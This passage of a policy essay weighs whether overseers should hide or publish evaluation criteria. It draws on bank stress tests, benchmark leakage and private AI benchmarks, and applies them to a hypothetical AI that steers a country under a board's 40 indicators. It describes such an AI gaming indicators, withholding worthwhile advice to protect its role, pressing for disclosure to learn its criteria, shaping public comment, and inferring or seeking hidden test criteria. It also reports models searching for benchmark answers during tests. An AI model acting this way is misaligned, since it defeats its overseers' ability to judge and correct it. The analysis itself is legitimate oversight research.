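In their theory, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only a noisy estimate. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society benefits from it only if it would hold up well enough. The safe asset always passes the test. The risky one passes if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark, which the bank knows. If the bank fails, it has to switch to the safe asset and suffers a cost c. If u is its gain from holding the risky asset and p is its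 chance of passing, it takes the risk when

pu − (1 − p)c ≥ 0.

If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank invests whenever the estimate is a pass, even if it knows the asset is bad. This is what gaming means in the model. If the regulator hides the estimate, the bank has to rely on its own knowledge, because a bad asset is more likely to fail. But it may also avoid good assets that could fail by bad luck.

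In this example, which uses invented numbers, half of risky assets are good and bring society a benefit of 1, while the rest are bad and do harm of 1. With either kind, the bank gains 1 if it passes the regulator's test and loses 3 if it fails, so it needs at least a 75% chance of passing to make holding the asset worthwhile. At the original pass mark, a bank with good assets passes 70% of the time and one with bad assets 30%. Lowering the mark raises these figures to 85% and 50%, as would happen if the regulator's errors followed a bell curve.

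| Policy | Good assets that go ahead | Bad assets that go ahead | Society's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate revealed, original mark | 70% | 30% | 0.20 |
| Estimate hidden, original mark | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Estimate hidden, lower mark | 85% | 0% | 0.425 |

Secrecy is the worst policy at the original pass mark because the bank is afraid to hold even good assets. If the regulator lowers the mark, a good asset's chance of passing rises above 75% while a bad asset's stays at or below it, so the bank holds only the good ones. Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator who can set the pass mark freely always does better by hiding the estimate than by revealing it.

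Partial disclosure can be better still when the bank loses little by failing the test. Suppose it loses only 0.1, so that it will submit any asset with at least a 9% chance of passing. To deter bad assets through secrecy alone, the regulator would need a test so hard that good assets passed only about 39% of the time. Society would then gain about 0.19, slightly less than the 0.20 it would gain if the regulator revealed the estimate and kept the original pass mark.

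Suppose the regulator instead sets a mark that 67% of good assets and 27% of bad ones would pass, and announces only the clearest passes, which include 20% of bad assets. A bank with a bad asset that hears no announcement now has slightly less than a 9% chance of passing, so it holds back. Some bad assets go ahead because their passes were announced, but far more good ones do too, and society gains about 0.23. In the published version, Leitner and Williams (2023) say that some disclosure may be best under conditions such as a high appetite for risk and capital shortfalls that are not very costly.

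Secrecy loses its advantage if the regulator has to use one pass mark for very different banks. A mark that reassures a timid bank will not restrain a bold one, and if the banks vary enough, revealing the estimate can be the better policy. Leitner and Williams also note that a bank might put its effort into predicting the test instead of studying its assets. If predicting the test is easy enough, publication could at least prevent that waste.

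### Overcaution in the 40-indicator example

An overcautious steering AI would look responsible. Suppose it concludes that the country should join a treaty to control dangerous pathogens, which would be very hard to leave. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the board will judge the treaty favourably, but it does not know how the board measures or weights reversibility. If the AI would lose three times as much from having its role narrowed as it would gain from a good verdict, it is in the same position as the bank with the good asset. It might instead recommend a pilot scheme, a further review, or a weaker agreement with an exit clause.

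The country would lose a worthwhile treaty, and the board might never find out. Reversibility would look excellent, and no indicator would record the advice that the AI did not give. If this happened across health, defence and energy, the country would keep many options open but achieve little. Publishing a few worked examples could distort the advice in another way. Leitner and Williams suggest that if a regulator demonstrates its model on sample portfolios, too many banks may copy those portfolios. An AI might likewise favour policies that resemble the board's examples.

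By analogy with the banks, the board should make its test more lenient. It could announce that it will narrow the AI's role only if the share of reversible decisions falls below 50%, instead of 70%, while keeping its method of estimating that share secret. A bank can always choose a safe asset, but a government that delays a decision on pathogens also takes a risk, which the bank model leaves out. The board would need some way to count missed opportunities against the AI, such as asking outside experts each year which proposals the AI should have made.

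### Do the assumptions hold for a steering AI?

Nobody knows what attitude to risk a steering AI would have. Training that rewards a high average score gives a model no obvious reason to avoid gambles, and hidden weights would be useless if it didn't avoid them. However, a pass/fail verdict can make an AI act as if it had an attitude to risk. In the earlier example, the AI has 10 units of effort to divide, and we can assume it aims only to pass. If the pass mark is 4, an even split always passes, while putting everything on one task passes half the time. If the mark is 8, an even split never passes, but the gamble still works half the time. The AI would therefore split its effort under the lower mark and gamble under the higher one, which is another reason to combine secrecy with a lenient test.

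Frequent draws weaken the effect. If the board averaged the results of 100 independent draws, and the AI again valued its score at the square root, luck would mostly cancel out. After accounting for the 2% difference in effort, putting everything into the easier task would be worth about 2.233, compared with 2.225 for an even split, so the AI would go back to neglecting the harder task. A board that wanted balance would have to give a few draws a lot of weight, which would make its verdicts less fair and less accurate.

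The assumption that the agent knows its costs better than the overseer does is probably realistic, since the AI would know far better than the board which indicators were easy to raise. This favours secrecy. But hidden weights work best when the two tasks' costs are nearly equal. If the coin toss decides which task the board rewards at all (k = 0), the formula for the gap reduces to ln λ / rβ. The gap is then about 90 times as large when one task costs six times as much as the other as when it costs 2% more, and in practice the AI might drop the more costly task altogether.

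Overseers need to bind themselves more in some schemes than in others. In the model of Ederer and colleagues, the employer can choose the weights while the worker is working, or even after seeing the results, and secrecy still encourages balance. Braverman and Garg's evaluator has to keep a promise that it would rather break. A regulator that uses partial disclosure must also keep such a promise, because once it has seen a bank clearly pass, it would do better to stay silent and keep the bank cautious.

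A board also has to be willing to act on a bad verdict. After some years, ministries might depend so heavily on the AI that narrowing its role would disrupt the government. If the AI expected the board to back down, it would have little to lose by failing, and hiding the indicators would not deter it much. Keeping a second adviser ready to take over would make the threat to narrow the AI's role more believable.

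## What have secret test sets taught AI evaluators?

People who test AI models have practical experience of choosing between public and concealed criteria, because they have to decide whether to publish their test questions. Those questions usually come in benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models.

### What happens to published questions

Language models learn from text gathered across the web, so a published benchmark tends to end up in the training data of later models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a way to detect this. The researchers gave a model a few solved examples and one unsolved question from a benchmark, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out the benchmark's next questions in order, with the correct answers, although the prompt contained none of them. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu,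 reproduced the typo "examble" from one coding problem.

Across many prompts, the Baidu model recited 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a test of general knowledge. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and zero. The researchers recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for recited questions. The Baidu model's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models tested. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved some of the recited questions without having memorised them.

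Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, for example by practising on similar ones. For a test called MaxxBench, Lo and Lo slightly changed 89 familiar coding tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro on both versions. It succeeded in 84% of its attempts at the original tasks but only 68% at the changed ones. The model also seemed to have learned some grading rules that its instructions left out. When the researchers had it list its instructions for a task that asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, it included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the tests used for grading. Hiding a test from a model while it works does little if the model was already trained on that test.

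OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports a similar problem with a popular coding benchmark. For some tasks, every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original programmer's solution or exact details of the problem.

The harm from leaked questions depends on how people use the scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models and found that leaks mostly raised everyone's scores by similar amounts. The Baidu model looks like an exception. Such inflation is less of a problem for someone choosing between models than for the board in the 40-indicator example, which compares one AI with a pass mark and can pass a bad one if its score is inflated.

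*M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a test of grammar and translation, notes that evaluators can sometimes detect a leak of test questions but cannot undo it. The test's designers keep the questions private and publish only the scores and a few examples. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) proposes releasing questions in a form that people can use to test a model but that a model cannot learn from. This would not be enough for a steering AI, which could read its criteria while doing its job. NIST, the US government's standards institute, reports that the company Scale AI has already caught models searching the web for benchmark answers during tests. Blocking one website that hosted many benchmarks reduced the models' performance by about 15%.

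### Public design, private content

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recommend publishing a benchmark's design and hiding its content, and they compare five existing tests with this ideal. The design is what the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does. The content is the questions, the answers, the rule for marking a response correct and the formula that combines the marks.

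| Test | Who runs it | What it hides | Why people trust it, or don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, for US college admissions | College Board | Questions still in use | Published specifications, outside review, and studies of how well scores predict college grades |
| Face Recognition Vendor Test | NIST | Test data, often even after the test | No commercial stake, detailed reports on errors and bias, open to any vendor |
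| SEAL, for language models | Scale AI, which also supplies training data | Questions and thresholds | Published general method, but the training data it supplies to clients may resemble its tests |
| Chatbot Arena | Founded by academics, now a company | Upcoming questions, which users make up as they go | Open voting records, but large developers get more data |
| HELM | Stanford University | Almost nothing, except some medical items | Anyone can check it, but models can train on the questions |

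NIST and Scale AI hide much the same things, yet Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST as high and trust in Scale AI as moderate. The main difference is that NIST has nothing to sell to the companies it tests. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not survey results, but they suggest that people will accept a secret test more readily from an independent body.

The scoring rule is hard to assign to either part. Truong and colleagues define it as content, and they say Chatbot Arena's known, fixed formula encourages developers to optimise for it. But they also list scoring criteria among what a transparent design should disclose. A board following their advice would therefore not know whether to publish its scoring weights.

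Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, reach a similar recommendation through an economic model. A benchmark's validity, B, changes from one period to the next according to

B(next) = (1 − δ)B(now) + A

where δ is the rate at which the benchmark wears out and A is the validity that its owners add by renewing it. If both stay constant, validity settles at A/δ, so halving the wear does as much good as doubling the renewal. Publishing live questions increases δ, because developers can train on them. Publishing procedures increases A, because it makes the owners more accountable. Esposito and Zhang would therefore disclose who governs a benchmark, how it chooses its question writers, how it checks for leaks and when it retires old questions. The model assumes both effects of publication, so it explains the recommendation without testing it.

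They also expect renewing the test sets to become more expensive. A question that every model gets right no longer helps compare them, and few experts can write questions hard enough for the best models. On a platform that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation, the pay premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter.

### Testing a model means showing it the questions

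Truong and colleagues point out that evaluators usually reach a commercial AI model through its developer's servers, so they have to send the complete question each time. The developer can store it and train the next model on it, whereas people who sit the SAT remember only some of the questions and can tell only so many others. A secret AI test question may therefore stop being secret the first time anyone uses it, and the company that learns it has a strong interest in the result. Scale AI tries to deal with this by excluding models that may already have been exposed to its questions in this way. Truong and colleagues recommend rotating the hidden questions, generating new ones and limiting how often any model is tested on them.

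The board would partly avoid this problem because it would mostly measure the country. Its auditors could read a ministry's files or interview an official without sending the AI anything. But if the board also wanted to test the AI directly, perhaps by asking what it would advise about an imaginary treaty, it would have the same problem as any other evaluator and would need either new questions each time or a copy of the AI on computers the developer could not monitor.

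### Randomised private benchmarks

Secret questions don't help much if the developer knows which skills the test covers and neglects the rest. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study an evaluator who can test only some of the tasks that matter to society, while the developer may know of others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator draws one task at random from a secret list, the developer will work on everything it thinks might be on it, which can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

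The scheme works only if the developer has a suitable idea of what the test might contain. Let μ describe how much each task matters to society and π the developer's beliefs about what the evaluator might test. The loss to society from misdirected effort is at most

4B × TV(μ, π)

where B is now the largest difference that any task could show between two models. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if μ and π are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. A developer whose beliefs match society's priorities will therefore do what society wants. Unlike the coin toss studied by Ederer and colleagues, this does not require a dislike of risk, because society in this model wants a high average across tasks and does not care about balance for its own sake.

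A score based on one task is very noisy, so an evaluator would prefer to use several, but then each round reveals more of the list to the developer. If there are N tasks in total, the evaluator reveals k of them per round, and B is the largest possible loss, then the upper limit on the loss after t rounds is 4B × kt/(kt + N), even if the developer's beliefs were accurate to begin with. With 400 tasks and 10 revealed per round, the limit reaches 44% of B after five rounds. After 14 rounds it exceeds B, so it no longer guarantees anything. If the evaluator reveals only one task per round, the guarantee lasts for 133 rounds, but the variance of the score is about 10 times as large.

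Truong and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep looking for gaps in their lists, using incident reports and audits, and adjust the test to cover them. They simulated this with tasks based on a real benchmark. Misdirected effort grew steadily when the evaluator made no corrections, but rose and then fell when the evaluator made them. The worst policy was to reveal many tasks and update rarely, which they say many benchmarks do by default.

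The models in the last section mostly supported hiding which indicators a board had drawn from a published list. This one supports hiding the list itself. Forty indicators will leave something out, such as the survival of minority languages, and an AI that knows the list can neglect whatever is missing without hurting its score. Hiding the list won't prevent this if the AI can guess its contents from the board's legal mandate and the surveys the board pays for. Secrecy also makes the list harder to correct. Citizens can complain about bad results without seeing the list, but they can't point out that it omits languages. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability, although their model does not include this drawback.

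### What can go wrong in private

A hidden test may not measure what it is publicly described as measuring. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, a regulator, investors and 51 groups of customers, with language models making many of the strategic decisions. They compared published scores with how well each developer's model met the needs of relevant customers. When all 13 benchmarks were private instead of public, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction was smaller for 10 and larger for three.

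One of the three was a test of clinical reasoning, which should have rewarded mainly medical knowledge. The private version gave more credit for general reasoning, which the models were already good at, so their scores rose even though they were no more useful to customers. This result follows largely from Dave and colleagues' decision to represent secrecy as a shift in what the test rewards, and they present it as a hypothesis for others to check. If it happened in practice, outsiders would struggle to notice it, because they could not compare the questions with the test's description.

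FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems created by the AI research group Epoch AI, shows how conflicts of interest can arise. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25% on it. Other companies' models and earlier models had scored under 2%, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had paid for the problems, but many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know this.

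Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see most of the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and its written consent to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI promised to withhold the solutions to 50 problems so that it could test OpenAI's models independently, but it was still finalising that set after OpenAI had announced the score. Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, in a statement quoted in the online forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

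None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but outsiders had no way to check. When Epoch AI later tested the released version of o3, the model scored lower. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch's possible explanations: OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different selection of problems. Researchers without access to the problems could not find out which explanation was right.

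The problems also contained many mistakes. In June 2026, a year and a half after the launch, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. According to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores then rose across the board, but the ranking of models stayed similar. Public benchmarks can be faulty too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken, often because the tests require something the instructions don't mention. But OpenAI didn't need permission to look for those faults, because it examined a public set of tasks.

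Secrecy can also favour some developers over others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had an undisclosed policy of letting a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If scores are partly luck, the best of 27 will probably look better than it is. An estimated 19.2% of the site's data went to Google and 20.4% to OpenAI, while 83 models with publicly downloadable weights received 29.7% between them.

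Singh and colleagues disclose that some of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They asked the organisers to publish every result and to set a public limit on private testing. The harm here came from concealing how the organisers treated different companies, which did nothing to protect the questions. The organisers' commercial ties with AI developers have since become closer. In September 2025, the company behind the leaderboard, then called LMArena and now Arena, announced a service that evaluates models for developers, including those it ranks.

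### How well does the comparison fit a steering AI?

A mathematics problem usually has an answer that experts can agree on, and a computer program can sometimes check a proposed answer even when nobody knows the correct one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems relies on such programs, and Epoch AI sells access to them on equal terms. However, no program can check whether a country has the right balance between reversibility and stability.

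Esposito and Zhang note that the hardest test questions may also have disputed answers, which experts have to settle by discussion. But a disagreement between doctors about a diagnosis is about a fact, and their training gives them special authority to settle it. A disagreement about how much stability to give up for reversibility is partly about values, and the board's experts have no better claim to settle it than other citizens.

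This affects which parts of a test overseers can reasonably hide. The formula that combines the marks on a mathematics test is a technical detail, but the board's decision to count reversibility three times as much as reported trust is a political judgement. If the board followed Truong and colleagues' definition of content, it would hide that judgement along with the questions. The split between design and content is useful for a steering AI only if the weights are made public or someone other than the board can contest them.

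Publishing the design would also reassure the public less than it does for the SAT. The College Board can show that students with higher SAT scores tend to get better grades at college. The overseers would have to show that countries with good scores on the 40 indicators later turned out well, but they have only one country to study, and its outcome is not yet known. Even AI evaluators lack this kind of evidence about their own policies. Dave and colleagues used a simulation partly because no natural experiment keeps a set of benchmarks fixed while changing whether they are private. The overseers could publish their reasons for choosing each indicator, but without evidence that the indicators work, the public would have more reason to ask to see them.

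Secret questions are also replaceable, because if one leaks, an expert can write another that tests the same skill. But if the AI learns that the board cares about reversibility, the board cannot start caring about something else instead. It can replace the indicator it uses to measure reversibility, but there may be only a few good ones, and each leak would use one up.

Some parts of the board's work do resemble a secret test. When the board examines whether officials can explain decisions, it tests a known skill and can compare their answers with the recorded reasons. It can choose different officials and decisions every year, and the case for hiding those choices until the examination is about as strong as the case for hiding SAT questions until the test. But when the board measures the share of large decisions that are reversible, it has no sample to hide, because there are few enough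 large decisions for it to count them all.

The lessons about who keeps the secret also apply where there is no answer key. The company that develops the AI should not pay for the board's indicators, own them or see them before others do. It should also have to register every version it tests against them. Otherwise it could do what Meta did on Chatbot Arena, where it tested 27 versions, and offer the government whichever one happened to score best.

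## What happened when a bank regulator published its tests?

The US Federal Reserve stress-tests large banks every year. For over a decade it kept important parts of the test secret, largely so that banks could not game it, and it published them only after the banks sued. AI evaluators can mostly decide for themselves what to hide, but the Fed is a public agency that has to justify its rules. A board overseeing an AI that steers society would be in a position more like the Fed's.

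### How the test works

Tarullo (2016), then a governor of the Fed, described four steps in its stress tests in a speech titled *Next Steps in the Evolution of Stress Testing*. Banks send the Fed detailed data on their loans, investments, income and expenses. The Fed writes a scenario, such as a deep recession in which house prices collapse. The Fed then runs the banks' data through its own models to project each bank's losses and revenues over nine quarters. Finally, it publishes the results.

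Banks care about the results because the results help determine how much capital each bank must have. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first, and regulators measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. In Tarullo's example, a bank's capital falls from 13% to 8% in the hypothetical recession, so the bank needs a 5% buffer on top of the ordinary 4.5% minimum. One of the largest banks might need another 3%, for a total of 12.5%. If it fell below that, it would face limits on dividends and executive bonuses. The Fed adopted a version of this buffer in 2020.

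### What the Fed kept secret

By 2016 the Fed was publishing nearly everything about its scenarios, along with general descriptions of its models. It refused to publish the models' full computer code, and Tarullo gave two reasons. Banks could use the code to find risks that the model underestimated, and so appear safer than they were. They might also copy the Fed's model instead of relying on their own, creating what he called a "model monoculture", in which the whole banking system would miss the same risks.

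Tarullo contrasted the test with an emissions rule. A factory that does exactly what the rule requires has achieved its purpose, but a bank that arranges its assets to minimise the losses the Fed projects may be as fragile as before. He accepted that secrecy left outsiders few opportunities to assess the models, and said a separate group of experts within the Fed reviewed them instead.

The timing of the test gave further protection, because banks learned each scenario too late to change the holdings it was applied to. The Fed used balance sheets as of 31 December and announced the scenarios by 15 February.

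Tarullo also described a problem with leaving banks unsure what the Fed wanted. The Fed expected less elaborate planning from smaller banks, but many of them doubted this. They felt pressure to match the models and paperwork of the largest banks because they feared the Fed would publicly reject their plans.

### From a lawsuit to a final rule

The law normally requires US agencies to publish proposed rules and consider public comments. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Four Takeaways from the Fed's Proposed Stress Test Changes* reports an argument that secret models might break this law, because nobody can comment on a model they have not seen. The argument became harder to reject after 2020, when the test results began to directly affect banks' capital requirements. Tarullo had proposed that link in the speech where he defended secrecy.

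In December 2024, the Fed announced that it would seek comment on its models and scenarios. Bank trade associations sued later that month. Bowman (2025), the Fed governor in charge of bank supervision, said in her *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the Fed should have acted earlier instead of waiting until a lawsuit was inevitable.

On 24 October 2025, the Federal Reserve's governors voted 6 to 1 for a proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). The Fed published the equations and coefficients of its models at the same time. It also proposed a new timetable, which Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency* summarises.

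| Part of the test | Before | As proposed in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Equations and coefficients | Secret, apart from general descriptions, key variables and some sample loss rates | Published every year, with public comment on important changes |
| Scenarios | Announced in final form by 15 February | Published for comment by 15 October, final by 15 February |
| Date of the balance sheets tested | 31 December | 30 September |
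| Date of the trading positions tested | Any date in a five-month window | Any date in a full year |

The earlier balance-sheet date would let the Fed publish a scenario for comment without giving banks time to adjust to it, although the data would be three months older. The wider window for trading positions would make it harder for a bank to look safe only on the dates the Fed might test. So even as the Fed made its models public, it tried to keep banks from knowing in advance what it would test and when.

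This protects the scenario much better than the models. The scenario changes each year, but most of the equations carry over, so a bank can use this year's equations to choose next year's assets.

In February 2026, the Fed settled that year's scenarios but kept banks' capital buffers unchanged until 2027, so that it could first consider comments on the models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). On 30 September 2026, the governors adopted the final rules, again by 6 to 1, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The rules are largely the same as the proposals, and TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* sets out the main terms:

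- The Fed will invite public comment every year on its scenarios and on any important changes to its models.
- It will test banks with large trading operations against two sudden market shocks, and count whichever causes the bigger loss.
- From 2028, it will base a bank's buffer on the average of its last two yearly results.

Using two shocks makes some gaming less rewarding. In an invented example, a bank would lose 10 in one shock and 9 in the other, and could cheaply cut the first loss to 2. If the Fed used only the first shock, the bank's counted loss would fall by 8. If the Fed used both and counted the larger loss, it would fall by only 1, from 10 to 9.

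Averaging makes requirements steadier but delays the consequences of a bad result. If a bank's results implied a buffer of 3% one year and 6% the next, it would need only 4.5% in the second year. The Fed expects the changes together to roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing the total capital banks must hold.

### Would banks game a published test?

Michael Barr, who had led bank supervision before Bowman, cast the vote against the proposal. In an earlier speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), he compared full disclosure to handing out the questions before an exam. As an example of gaming, he described how some banks in the late 2010s bought "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely, and they cut some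 banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But they were short-term, and renewing them as a real recession began would have been far too expensive.

Those banks gamed the test while the Fed's equations were still secret. They only needed to know that the scenario would resemble a deep recession, which was public knowledge. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem. The example is good evidence that banks will game the test if they can, but weaker evidence for secrecy, which did not stop them. Barr's main worry about the published models is that banks could buy more of the assets whose risks the models underestimate.

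Randall Guynn, then a partner at Davis Polk, a law firm that represents large banks, thought much of what people call gaming was indistinguishable from compliance. In *A Case for Full Model, Scenario and Results Transparency*, Guynn (2019) asked whether drivers who average 74.9 when the speed limit is 75 are gaming the limit or complying with it. He thought the Fed should ban and punish any real manipulation it could identify, rather than hide the model.

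He is right that the two can look identical. Suppose a bank sells its office loans because the Fed's model projects heavy losses on them, and buys farm loans because the model projects light ones. The bank has become safer, as the Fed intended, if the model is accurate, but more fragile while appearing safer if the model underestimates the risk of farm loans. The bank does the same thing in both cases and may have the same motive. But this weakens Guynn's remedy, because the Fed can't write a rule against exploiting an error it doesn't know about, and once it does know, it can correct the model.

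Guynn also expected little harm from a model monoculture. He argued that a rational bank will follow its own model if it shows more risk than the Fed's, so publication would, if anything, push banks towards assets that are too safe. This assumes that banks act on their own best estimate of risk even when the Fed would let them hold less capital, and the macro hedges suggest that some banks do not.

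He conceded only that the Fed could keep the market shock secret until after the date on which it measured trading positions, because the shock was meant to test how banks coped with a surprise.

Guynn has since moved from the banks' side to the regulator's. In March 2026, Chris Prentice of Reuters reported that Guynn was to direct the Fed's supervision and regulation division, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked how he was handling potential conflicts of interest.

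Supporters and opponents of disclosure agree that it would probably lead banks to hold less spare capital. Barr objected that this would leave them weaker in a crisis. In its proposal, the Fed counted greater certainty as a benefit because banks could plan better and might lend more. Whether a secret test makes banks prudent or overcautious depends on how much capital they ought to hold, and publishing the test cannot resolve that question.

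### Does public comment improve a test?

Bowman argued that disclosure would promote due process and make the models more reliable. She also complained that banks had no meaningful way to appeal. In statements with the same title as hers, Christopher Waller (2025) said that disclosure would build confidence in the test's fairness, and Stephen Miran (2025) said that the test had never faced the rigorous scrutiny that public comment would provide. Miran also called the assumptions behind the proposed 2026 scenarios largely implausible.

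Banks could sometimes get errors corrected under the old system. The Fed's proposal cites an appeal that Goldman Sachs won in 2024 as an example of useful feedback. But banks had little reason to appeal a result that was too lenient, and academics and investors had no comparable way to find errors.

Barr thought public comment would have the same bias. In his October 2025 statement (Barr, 2025), he predicted a "one-way ratchet" in which banks would object to whatever raised their requirements and stay silent about risks the models missed. SIFMA (2026), a securities-industry group, commented in a joint letter with other trade associations. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that had sued, argued that concerns about gaming were misplaced or greatly overstated. According to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026), at least two provisions in the final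 framework came from public comments.

Barr also said that the models had already become more lenient. If the Fed had used its new models of credit, market and operational risk in 2024 or 2025, banks' projected capital would have been higher by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed expected a new model of banks' revenue to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model relied on banks' own estimates, which they would have an incentive to make more optimistic. His figure measures the effect of changing the models, not how much banks would gain by reading them.

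His other main objection was that the tests would stagnate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to put its stress-test models through public comment. It failed to keep them up to date, and its tests missed the growing danger. Guynn blamed a weak regulator and thought the Fed could act faster, with comment periods of 30 days or less. When the Fed held capital buffers unchanged in February 2026, Barr said in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026) that the stagnation he had predicted was already happening. That delay came during a one-time overhaul, so it may not be typical.

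Barr's alternative was for the Fed to set capital buffers by a published rule rather than by stress tests, and to use the tests only to learn about risks. The Fed could then keep the tests secret and change them quickly, and in his view it would no longer have a legal reason to publish them. He accepted that a general rule would fit each bank's risks less closely.

### What the 2027 test could show

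Nobody yet knows whether publication has made the test better or worse. The June 2026 test used largely unchanged models, according to the Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026), and the Fed will first use its newly adopted models in 2027. Even then, lower projected losses could mean that banks had become safer, that they had learned to exploit the models, or that the models had become more lenient. Researchers could check whether banks are concentrating in assets for which the models project unusually small losses. A severe recession would be a better check, because the Fed could compare its projections with banks' actual losses.

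Barr pointed out that the Fed published its models while it was still asking for comments on whether to do so. If the comments had persuaded it that publishing was a mistake, it could have made the models secret again only by substantially changing them. A board would be wise to decide whether publication is a good idea before it releases its indicators, especially if it has few good replacements for them.

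### How far the case applies to a steering AI

The banks wanted disclosure for their own benefit, but some of their arguments were good. A steering AI might similarly advise ministers that citizens have a right to see how the board judges it. That might be true even if the AI's real aim was to see the indicators itself. The board could not reject the argument just because the AI made it, but it could ask whether people who would gain nothing from a lenient test also wanted disclosure, and what they needed to see. The company that developed the AI might also sue the board, as the banks sued the Fed. By analogy, its case would probably be stronger if a bad verdict automatically narrowed the AI's role.

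Barr's alternative would let the board publish the rules that bind the AI and keep a separate set of tests secret. Tests without consequences would not deter the AI much, but they would help the board notice problems. They might also affect the AI's behaviour somewhat if a bad result led to a full investigation.

Slow updating could be more dangerous with an AI than with banks. For example, the 40-indicator board would wrongly count as reversible the treaty that governments can leave only in its first five years. If the board noticed the error in October and consulted on a correction until February, the AI could recommend several such treaties in the meantime. The board could limit the damage by applying the corrected indicator to every decision made after it announced the problem. It could also copy the Fed's use of two market shocks by measuring reversibility over both five and 20 years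 and counting the worse result.

A monoculture could develop inside the government too. If ministries knew exactly how the board measured reversibility, their lawyers might check only whether a treaty met the five-year test and stop asking whether the country could actually withdraw. The board would then lose one of its best chances to learn if the test was wrong.

The case for public comment depends on people being able to find errors independently of whoever is being tested. Banks lobby, hire lawyers and supply much of the data, but they do not write most of what regulators and citizens read about banking. A steering AI might brief the ministers who respond to the board's proposals, while the same system or a closely related one helps citizens draft comments and officials summarise them. Thousands of comments could then reflect what one system had written about how it should be judged,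 even if every commenter was sincere.

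## Could a capable AI work out hidden criteria?

Some banks beat the Fed's stress test without seeing its equations, because they could guess roughly what kind of recession it would contain. A steering AI would likewise need to know the board's list of indicators only well enough to predict which plans would score well. It might learn this much by reading, reasoning about what people value, watching how the overseers react, or seeking out information it had no permission to have.

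### Reading and reasoning

A board could keep its criteria secret and still leave plenty of clues. Parliament would have debated the board's mandate, academics would have proposed indicators, and former board members would give interviews. Much of this would end up in text that developers use to train AI models, or that an AI can find with a search.

According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), answers to one test of web research leaked through academic papers, blog posts and the code-sharing site GitHub. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, add that a model trained on much of the internet might recognise any benchmark, even one it has never seen, by inferring it from other data. They also expect the most useful benchmarks to leave the most public traces. A board with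 real power over a country's main adviser would likewise leave many public traces.

Even if the criteria never leaked, a capable AI could guess some of them because they would not be arbitrary. MacAskill's published conditions for a viatopia include open options and stable structures, so an AI that knew its overseers wanted a viatopia could guess that they would measure reversibility. An AI that gives good political advice has to predict what citizens will accept and what ministers will regret. The same ability would help it predict what a board of such people would measure, and the board could hardly remove that ability without making the AI's advice worse.

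Details are harder to guess. The AI might be almost certain that the board cares about reversibility, but unsure whether it looks five years ahead or seven. This uncertainty prevents only the tricks that depend on the detail. For example, the treaty with a five-year exit window would fail a seven-year test. But putting a repeal clause in every law would improve the AI's score on almost any measure that counted such clauses.

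### What ten verdicts reveal

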